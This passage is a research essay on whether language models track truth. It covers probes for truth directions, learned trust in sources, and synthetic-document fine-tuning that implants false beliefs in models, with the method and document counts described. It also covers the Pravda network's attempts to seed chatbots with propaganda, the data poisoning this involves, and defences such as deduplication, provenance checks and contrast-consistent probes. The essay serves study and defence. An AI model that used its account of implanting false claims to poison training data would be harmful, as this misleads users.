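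Later work suggests that models only partly learn a general notion of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for truth are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both general signals of truth and signals specific to one domain.

A model can also lose what it has learned and regain it later in training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed models a series of obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked them to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has only learned what sounds true would do badly on these claims. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell during training. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple and more general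 ways of predicting text compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. This is less orderly than memorisation followed by a lasting representation of truth.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did (queen), together with definitions saying who each string stood for. Each definition carried either a reliable tag, which appeared only on definitions that fitted the answers, or an unreliable tag,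 which appeared only on definitions that did not.

Next, they trained the model on definitions of new strings, this time without any questions and answers. When they later asked about the new strings, the model's answers matched the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable one. Nothing in the new text rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so during the earlier training.

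The effect was small. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. One result is also hard to explain: when the researchers asked directly for a person's name, the model had learned even more from definitions with a brand-new tag than from those with the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. (When the researchers combined both stages of training into one, the reliable tag did best.)

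"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. This definition resembles Olsson's model of witnesses, in which agreement among witnesses raises our confidence in them, and it has the same weakness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings as reliable if enough of the corpus appears to support them.

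Relying on a good source can also spread its mistakes. In a variant of the experiment, definitions with the reliable tag were correct for about 95% of the strings, and those with the unreliable tag for about 5%. The model absorbed the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's correct ones, even though it had also seen answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. Favoring the reliable source may be sensible on average, but it would reinforce any misconception in an otherwise careful encyclopedia.

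Several studies have given models real or simulated information about where text comes from. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text, and the model did as well on a set of benchmarks after 60 billion tokens as a standard model after 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar gain from detailed quality scores, but none from coarse ones. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a model learned to prioritise useful documents marked with a special token, without being told what the token meant. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" there depended on how often the corpus covered a subject, not on whether the documents were consistent with other text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that source labels can make a model worse at working out from a short passage what kind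 of text it is reading.

Models can therefore use information about sources, but using it to learn faster is different from using it to find the truth. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced human ratings of source reliability moderately well. Krestnikov cites other work in which models that had learned conflicting claims followed the more formal and polished text. Formality is a reasonable clue to reliability in many corpora, but it is easy to imitate.

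### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

Suppose that a model ignores differences in reliability and believes each statement to the extent that authors assert it. Its beliefs can then be inconsistent even if every author is consistent. Take three authors with views on two claims, p and q, and on whether both are true:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | true | true | true |
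| Author 2 | true | false | false |
| Author 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

The majority accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q", which philosophers call a discursive dilemma. It arises only when the model has to answer yes or no. The vote shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent as probabilities, and so are the averaged votes of any group of consistent authors.

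Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that such dilemmas partly explain why language models contradict themselves. In their example, a model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. To test the idea, they simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items (imagine tennis players ranked by height) and wrote short texts comparing pairs of them. The researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each group's texts.

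When most authors had expressed a view on a comparison, the model's confidence was typically within 10 to 15 percentage points of the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints that a consistent ranking must satisfy. Models tended to be more inconsistent when the vote shares were more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54.

The measure of inconsistency is strict. If three comparisons cannot all be true, Betz and Richardson count a violation whenever the model's two lowest confidence levels add up to more than 1. Confidence levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore count as a violation, although they are coherent as probabilities. For example, exactly one comparison might be false, with a probability of 0.5 that it is the first, 0.3 that it is the second and 0.2 that it is the third.

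Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, they prompted the model with statements to which it assigned high probability, had it continue the text, and trained it on the continuations it rated most probable. For models trained on texts by groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and compared only players they ranked close together, violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

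Self-training probably worked because the authors' texts contained short arguments, such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C", and the models had learned to write similar ones. A model would sometimes reason from its own beliefs to a conclusion it did not believe, and training on this conclusion changed its beliefs. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that self-training also made similar models' beliefs more coherent as probabilities and helped the models adjust their other beliefs to new evidence.

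None of this shows whether the revised beliefs were more accurate, because the simulated players have no real heights. This matters because a model could remove the inconsistency in the three authors' majority answers by rejecting p, rejecting q or accepting "p and q", and the best choice depends on how reliable the authors are. Suppose p and q are unrelated, each has a prior probability of 0.5, and each author independently judges each of them correctly 80% of the time. One author's dissent cancels out another's agreement, so p and q each have a probability of 0.8. The probability of "p and q" is then 0.64, and the model should accept it even though two of the three authors do not. If the authors are right only 60% of the time, "p and q" has a probability of 0.36, and each of the majority's three answers is the best guess, although they cannot all be correct. If author 2 is right 95% of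 the time and the others 60%, the probability of q falls to 0.11, and the model should reject q.

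## Documents written to agree on a falsehood

A model that weighs authors by their reliability still needs an accurate count of them. If one organisation publishes ten thousand documents under different names, they appear to come from ten thousand separate sources but provide only as much evidence as one source.

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers deliberately train an existing model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that all assume the same false claim. Safety researchers use the technique to study how a model behaves when it believes something untrue, for example that nobody is testing it. The technique also shows how documents written to agree on a falsehood can affect a model.

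### One claim in many forms

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One description says that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It names a researcher as the discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades and explains what happens in the traders' brains.

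A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, proposed specific documents of each kind, and wrote and revised them. The researchers mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages for training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, varied their documents more systematically. They combined up to eighteen document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing. That allows almost 1,300 combinations per claim. A final edit removed hedging and allusions to the truth.

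Consistency affects belief more than realism does. When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents, belief rose substantially if the revisions made the documents fit the description better or support it more directly, but much less if they made the documents more realistic. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent made no difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that models learn more from definitions with a reliable tag, but their model had already seen that tag on definitions that fitted other text. A famous name in an invented article may be a much weaker signal than that tag.

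Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. Paraphrases of the description were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked about it directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much more likely to use it when reasoning about related subjects.

### How deep the belief goes

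Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would use an implanted claim without a reminder, defend it under challenge and represent it internally as true. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models usually applied the implanted claim in these tasks, unless it was blatantly false. But models that had only read the claim in their instructions did the same, so these tasks cannot distinguish belief from compliance.

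Researchers challenged two groups of models, one trained on documents that agreed on a false claim and one that had only read the claim in its instructions. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often abandoned it. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent with evidence from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference, and a model that reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens changed sides in at most 10% of cases.

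For the internal test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. However, they did the same for models that were only given the claim in their instructions, so this result doesn't guarantee that the belief will survive a challenge.

A stricter test used a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned 20 false and 20 true claims from synthetic documents. The researchers trained probes specifically to tell true claims from false ones, including the implanted ones, and tested them on topics left out of the probes' training. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones:

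| Kind of falsehood | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survives | Misses all |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survives | Misses three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survives | Catches most |
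| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often fails | Catches most |

A probe flagging a claim as false does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied partly on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. Success was also easier than it looks for the most recent events, because the real events were surprising and the original model already found many of the false versions plausible.

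### Does the rest of the corpus resist?

If true statements support one another, a false claim should be harder to implant when it clashes with more of what the model has learned. Several results fit this prediction. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how successfully claims were implanted. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in blatant errors kept increasing with more. When the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was false, belief in the blatant errors fell. Belief in the other claims changed little or not at all, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

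But a low starting probability can have two causes. The law that gravity weakens with the square of distance helps explain the orbits of planets, and it also appears in a vast number of texts. A false version of the law may start with a low probability because it conflicts with so much else, or because the true version appears so often in the training data. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a famous fact on which little depends with an obscure one on which a lot depends. Slocum and colleagues did not make this comparison.

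Models usually kept defending the more plausible false claims even when an opponent listed the contradictions. This suggests that conflict with other knowledge is not the main protection, since pointing it out should then have helped. The conflict also persisted in the model trained on the false law of gravity, whose answers depended on the question. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it.

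The invented documents also form a system of their own. The researchers wrote the background description partly to address awkward questions, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. The documents are a practical example of the alternative systems objection, and they resemble Krestnikov's consistent false rule, which models learned as readily as the true one.

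Training can also weaken a model's resistance to false claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many false claims, placing each claim in a special section of the prompt before its documents. They then put new claims in the same section. Before this training, the model acted on a new claim without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Blatant errors remained among the hardest claims for the model to defend when challenged. The models they trained on a single claim in the usual way did not correct the falsehood, and they also became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

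These experiments differ from planting a falsehood in a real corpus because half of the documents concerned one claim, and the model had finished its main training before it saw them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training biases a model's activations towards the implanted subject, and that using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduces the bias. In a real corpus, the planted documents would be a tiny fraction of the text and would compete with accurate ones throughout training. We therefore cannot use the figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents to estimate how many a propagandist would need.

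### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. According to ITC.ua, they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the French agency Viginum found that a single company in Crimea administers them.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, which it had tested on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of their responses and declined to answer in another 18%. The AI Incident Database reproduces the audit.

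*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

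The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that endorsed a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In an informal check in November 2025, a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gave two of NewsGuard's prompts to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both answered that the stories were false. But developers may have corrected their chatbots after NewsGuard's report, so later tests cannot show that its original figure was wrong.

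The *Misinformation Review* study attributes most of the problem to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Almost all the citations of Pravda came from prompts about details that only the network had reported. The study argues that if the network had influenced the chatbots more generally, citations would be expected across all kinds of prompts. The study is described as preliminary, and 13 prompts are too few to settle the matter.

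The two explanations are also compatible. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory that no journalist has heard of creates both the falsehood and the lack of other coverage. The network's sites then agree with one another, and no rival account contradicts them.

Audits from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on which questions are asked. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian front group. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. On these, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their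 answers. The audits used different questions, models and definitions, so the figures do not show a rise from 5% to 70% over time. They do suggest that chatbots are much more vulnerable to falsehoods on subjects that mainstream sources cover little or not at all.

### Training or web search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story can reach a user even if it played no part in the model's training. A citation of a Pravda page is mainly evidence that the chatbot found the page through search. A search may return only a few pages, so three sites run by the same operator could supply most of them. Developers can quickly block known sites from the search results.

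Training is harder to investigate. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But each monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only one page in 50,000.

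DFRLab could not check whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large base model it used, a version of Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023. It therefore tested older propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a text's presence in the archive does not guarantee that a model will be trained on it, let alone memorise it.

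A model can also memorise an article without believing it, so these tests can't establish DFRLab's claim that Pravda's presence will almost certainly skew future answers. DFRLab also says that the only cure for harmful content in a model's weights is to retrain it from scratch. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since a few thousand documents can replace a true belief with a false one and might also do the reverse.

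DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour may not grow with the size of the corpus. However, the study tested whether models produced gibberish in response to a particular phrase, not whether they treated a false claim as true.

The best evidence that coordinated texts affect models through training comes from research on China's state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese documents in an open training corpus for five-word sequences shared with known state-coordinated texts. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched.

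After additional training on as few as 6,400 such documents, Llama 2 gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Human judges also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, and rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to the government in 75% of comparisons.

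In an article for Good Authority, the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies could prove the case alone. Commercial developers do not reveal their training data, and text in Chinese may differ from text in English for many reasons. A favourable answer may also be true. Still, the training experiment shows that coordinated text can shift a model's answers, and the corpus search shows that a large amount of such text is available for training.

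### What removing duplicates can do

Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training. Faithful copies add no evidence, so keeping only one copy of an article published on 150 websites gives it roughly the weight it deserves.

Repetition can contribute a lot to implanting a belief. Slocum and colleagues reduced the number of different documents but repeated each one more often, keeping the amount of training constant. For plausible falsehoods, a much smaller set worked about as well. For one implausible claim, 2,000 documents shown about twenty times each produced the false answer 50% of the time, compared with 80% for 40,000 different documents. Removing copies would prevent this easy way of strengthening a claim, and it might have stopped the model from memorising the RT article.

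Deduplication that looks for shared runs of words will find a reprinted article and perhaps a light paraphrase. It will miss a claim repeated across different texts, such as a recipe, a textbook passage and an equipment manual that all assume cakes bake at 450°F. It would therefore leave the most effective documents in place, because varied documents are the ones that lead a model to apply a claim in its reasoning.

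A stricter program could group documents by what they assert and keep only a few for each claim, but that would also discard independent confirmation. If a hundred doctors report the same side effect after seeing different patients, a corpus builder would want to keep their reports. To tell them apart from a hundred articles by one propagandist, the builder needs to know where the documents came from.

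### Evidence of a common origin

Shared ownership is the most direct evidence that sites are not independent sources. Viginum's finding that one company runs the Pravda sites justifies treating them as a single source, however different their articles look. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile state actors, so that chatbots could exclude those sites from their searches. Such lists depend on investigations that go beyond the corpus, and they will miss networks that nobody has traced yet.

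When ownership is unknown, shared mistakes can help show whether one document was copied from another. Suppose an author gets a minor detail wrong 10% of the time, and there are ten equally likely ways to get it wrong. Two independent authors make the same mistake with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.001. If the second copies the first, the probability is 0.1, so a shared mistake is 100 times more probable under copying. A shared correct detail is only 1.1 times more probable under copying, because two independent authors would both get it right 81% of the time. The *Misinformation Review* study uses similar reasoning: several chatbots supported the same false claims, which would be unlikely if each had made up its answer separately. But this test works only if someone can establish that the detail is wrong, which is difficult in a data void because reliable information is scarce.

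A corpus builder could also check whether anything outside a group of documents supports their claim. The articles about Fibonacci trading might all cite the same researcher and the same analysis of 14 million trades. Real discoveries also produce many articles that cite one study, but they usually leave other traces, such as the researcher's earlier work, critics, or colleagues who mention her in other contexts. Another warning sign is a claim about an old subject that suddenly appears on dozens of sites that had never mentioned the subject. A complete lack of disagreement can also be a warning sign, although established facts such as the boiling point of water go undisputed too. A careful forger could make false documents pass most of these checks, but doing so would take extra work.

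Once a builder has found a group of documents with a common origin, labelling them as doubtful may not be enough, since explicit warnings had little effect on how well models learned plausible falsehoods. Removing most of the group, or giving it less weight in training, seems safer. But a common origin does not make a claim false. Hundreds of sites may repeat a health agency's advice on vaccines, and the advice is as credible as the agency. The builder should count those pages as one source, but still has to decide how far to trust it.

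## Probes trained to be consistent under negation

Researchers with access to a trained model can look for coherence among its activations instead of among its training documents. This might reveal the model's latent knowledge even when its output repeats a misconception. The simplest logical relation to look for is negation, since a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

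Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) based a method called contrast-consistent search on the relation between a statement and its negation, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to avoid relying on people to supply the correct answers, because people make mistakes and may be unable to check a more capable model's answers.

### How the method works

1. Write two versions of each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These form a contrast pair.
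2. Give each version to the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" versions.
4. Train a probe that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true.

The third step removes most of the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Otherwise the probe could give every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0, which would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

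Training adjusts the probe to minimise a loss, averaged over all the questions. For one question it is

loss = (P(yes) + P(no) − 1)² + min(P(yes), P(no))²

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term, for consistency, is zero when they add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. It is there because a probe that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly consistent.

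| P(yes) | P(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first row is a good result by this standard, and the second and third are poor. To answer a question, the researchers average P(yes) and 1 − P(no). In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

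### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all now out of date, on ten datasets that included movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%.

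They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected, but one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model still represented the right answers when its output was wrong. But the prefix may simply have confused the model, since correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect.

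A test on the model DeBERTa gives better evidence that the probes can find information the model's output doesn't show. The researchers designed the prompts so that the output would reveal little about the answer. The probe classified product reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the output.

### Which end of the scale is true?

The last row of the table has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer. If a probe separates truths from falsehoods perfectly, reversing its scale produces one that is wrong about everything and has the same loss, so consistency under negation can't be used to distinguish a set of statements from the set of their opposites.

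Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. This requires an answer key, but only to choose between the two options, and means no probe can score below 50%.

They also suggested a way to tell, without labels, which end of the probe's scale means "true". Suppose the probe puts two statements at opposite ends. One of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false, and the end where the probe puts that claim is the false end. This works because "and" treats truth and falsehood differently. But it requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements, and it assumes that the probe was already detecting truth.

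### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this assumption has no basis in the loss. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Now define a probe by

P(yes) = h and P(no) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h. "Are cats mammals?" and "Is the Earth flat?" both have 14 letters, so this probe answers "Yes" to both. With 100 questions there are 2^100 possible sets of answers, and a probe can give any of them with a loss of zero.

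A second theorem shows that we can make any probe, even an imperfect one, give whatever answers we like without changing its loss. To change its answer to a question, we replace both of its probabilities for that question with 1 minus their value. The loss stays the same if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which requires a small correction to the original formula.

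The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. An actual probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, and a model is unlikely to have a prominent signal for whether a question has an even number of letters. What a trained probe finds therefore depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and truth may or may not be one of them.

### Irrelevant words and Alice's opinion

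Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a set of movie reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. They then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations contained the right answer.

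This result seems odd because both versions of a question end with the same added word, so a probe that read only that word would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that models also seem to represent combinations of features. One such feature might be present for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and absent for the other two combinations, so that it changes whenever the answer changes, as truth does.

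In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated in each prompt whether she thought the review was positive or negative. They chose her opinion at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to state her opinion five times to get a clear effect.

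They point out that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion and could just detect whether the proposed answer matches the word used earlier in the prompt. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The examples in its prompt showed that Alice disliked capitalism and gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, but the prompt never gave her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the 50 probes repeated her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics.

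### How much the consistency term contributes

The consistency term may contribute little to the method's success. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler technique, which takes the difference between the two sets of activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (their top principal component). It was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as the full method. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two techniques gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would.

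The likely reason is that the method's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs. The two versions of a question are identical except for the answer, and subtracting the averages removes most of the effect of the answer word, so whether the answer is correct is one of the few things left to vary. The simpler technique still makes some use of consistency, because, as Laurito and colleagues show, the differences vary more along a direction in which the two versions take opposite values. Its success therefore shows that the method doesn't need this particular loss, but not that it could work without opposite answers.

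Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term from the loss in turn. They used a version of Llama 2 and five datasets on which the full method was 87% to 100% accurate. With only the confidence term, average accuracy was 81% to 100%. With only the consistency term, it was 60% to 70%. Changing the training to rule out the solution in which every probability is 0.5 did not reliably help, with accuracy at 58% to 74%.

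They explain this by noting that the activations hardly vary along some directions. The probe's two probabilities for each contrast pair are then close to 0.5 and add up to about 1, even if the model represents nothing of interest along those directions. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which correspond to salient features. Truth is often among the most salient features of a well-made set of contrast pairs, but "Banana" was also a highly salient feature.

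Schouten and Bloem suggest measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their version is about as accurate as the original, does not depend on random starting values, and produces a ranking of directions instead of a single probe. They applied it to COPA, a dataset of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top-ranked direction separated pleasant outcomes (a host's guests were gracious) from unpleasant ones (the guests went hungry). The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. A researcher without labels could see that two directions stood out, but would have to inspect examples to learn what each one meant.

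### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to keep probes from picking up irrelevant but salient features. They average the activations for the two versions of each question, which should cancel out anything that depends on which answer is correct. They then group these averages into clusters, so that prompts ending in "Banana" might form one cluster and prompts ending in "Shed" another. Within each cluster, instead of over the whole dataset, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version (here "positive" and "negative"), then rescale the results. Every prompt in the "Banana" cluster has the same added word, so a probe can no longer use that word to separate them.

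The table shows accuracy on movie reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Distraction | Original method | With clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The improvement is large, although the simpler difference-based technique barely changed when Alice's opinion was included (68% to 69%). Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion interfered with the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Mistral-7B, only a few probes tracked her opinion.

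The repair did not help when the prompt changed the quality of the answers the model was imitating. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, the original method scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With clusters, the scores were 65% and 76%. There was no distracting feature to remove, and it is unclear whether either probe was detecting the model's own knowledge or that of a character it was simulating.

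Clustering also depends on the averages containing no information about the truth. If a model already represents the right answer while reading the question, that information will be in both versions and could affect the clusters. Laurito and colleagues say this does not seem to happen in practice but needs more investigation.

### Two reports from one source

In the theory of testimony, agreement between witnesses is evidence of truth when each witness is credible and independent of the others. The two reports in a contrast pair are not independent, because both come from the same model and researchers train the probe to make them consistent.

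Suppose a detective asks a witness whether Smith is guilty, and then whether Smith is innocent. An honest witness answers "yes" and "no", and so does a witness who picked Smith at random and is sticking to the story. If we already know that the witness will be consistent, the second answer adds no evidence about Smith. Likewise, if we already know that a probe is consistent, its answer for a statement's negation adds no evidence about whether the statement is true. If the probe remains consistent on new questions, that is some evidence that the model represents a feature that changes with the answer, but not that the feature is truth.

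The loss also does not measure whether claims about different questions support one another. Each term in the loss covers one statement and its negation, so no term compares the probe's answer about cats with its answer about dogs. The answers are connected only because the probe uses the same direction for every question.

### Adding more logic

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model would satisfy the consistency properties of truth, and suggested adding more constraints. Their argument is stronger when the constraints cover more logical relations than negation alone. The rule about even numbers of letters satisfies negation because we define its answers to the "No" versions so that it does. But it would usually fail on "and", because the length of a combined statement doesn't depend on whether both parts are true.

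*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which tests models' outputs rather than probes, scores each kind of constraint by how informative it is. Negation scores 1, and implication, as in "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal", scores 0.415. These scores match the bits of information each constraint provides. Negation allows two of the four ways to label a pair of statements true or false, which gives −log₂(2/4) = 1 bit. Implication allows three, which gives −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.415 bits.

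Implication may be more useful for finding truth despite its lower score, because it connects different claims. Ten statements can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. Requiring each statement to have the opposite truth value from its negation rules out none of them. But if each statement implies the next, only 11 combinations remain. These still include one in which every statement is true and one in which every statement is false, and logic alone can't rule out either.

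Some evidence suggests that truth in particular passes such tests in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes with correct labels on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics in models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, on five in a 70-billion-parameter model, and on all six in a version of that model trained to follow instructions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well for "or" on some topics.

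*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the result also depends on which layer of the model is probed. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth of 32 layers. But in layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements backwards, rating the true ones as false. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both negated statements and statements joined by "and".

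The same probes failed when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different form. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the direction in which the activations separated true statements from false ones.

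These experiments support half of the argument for richer constraints. They show that a direction chosen with labels can behave like truth under several logical operations, but the researchers did not test how many other directions would do the same. Farquhar and colleagues expect that many would, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

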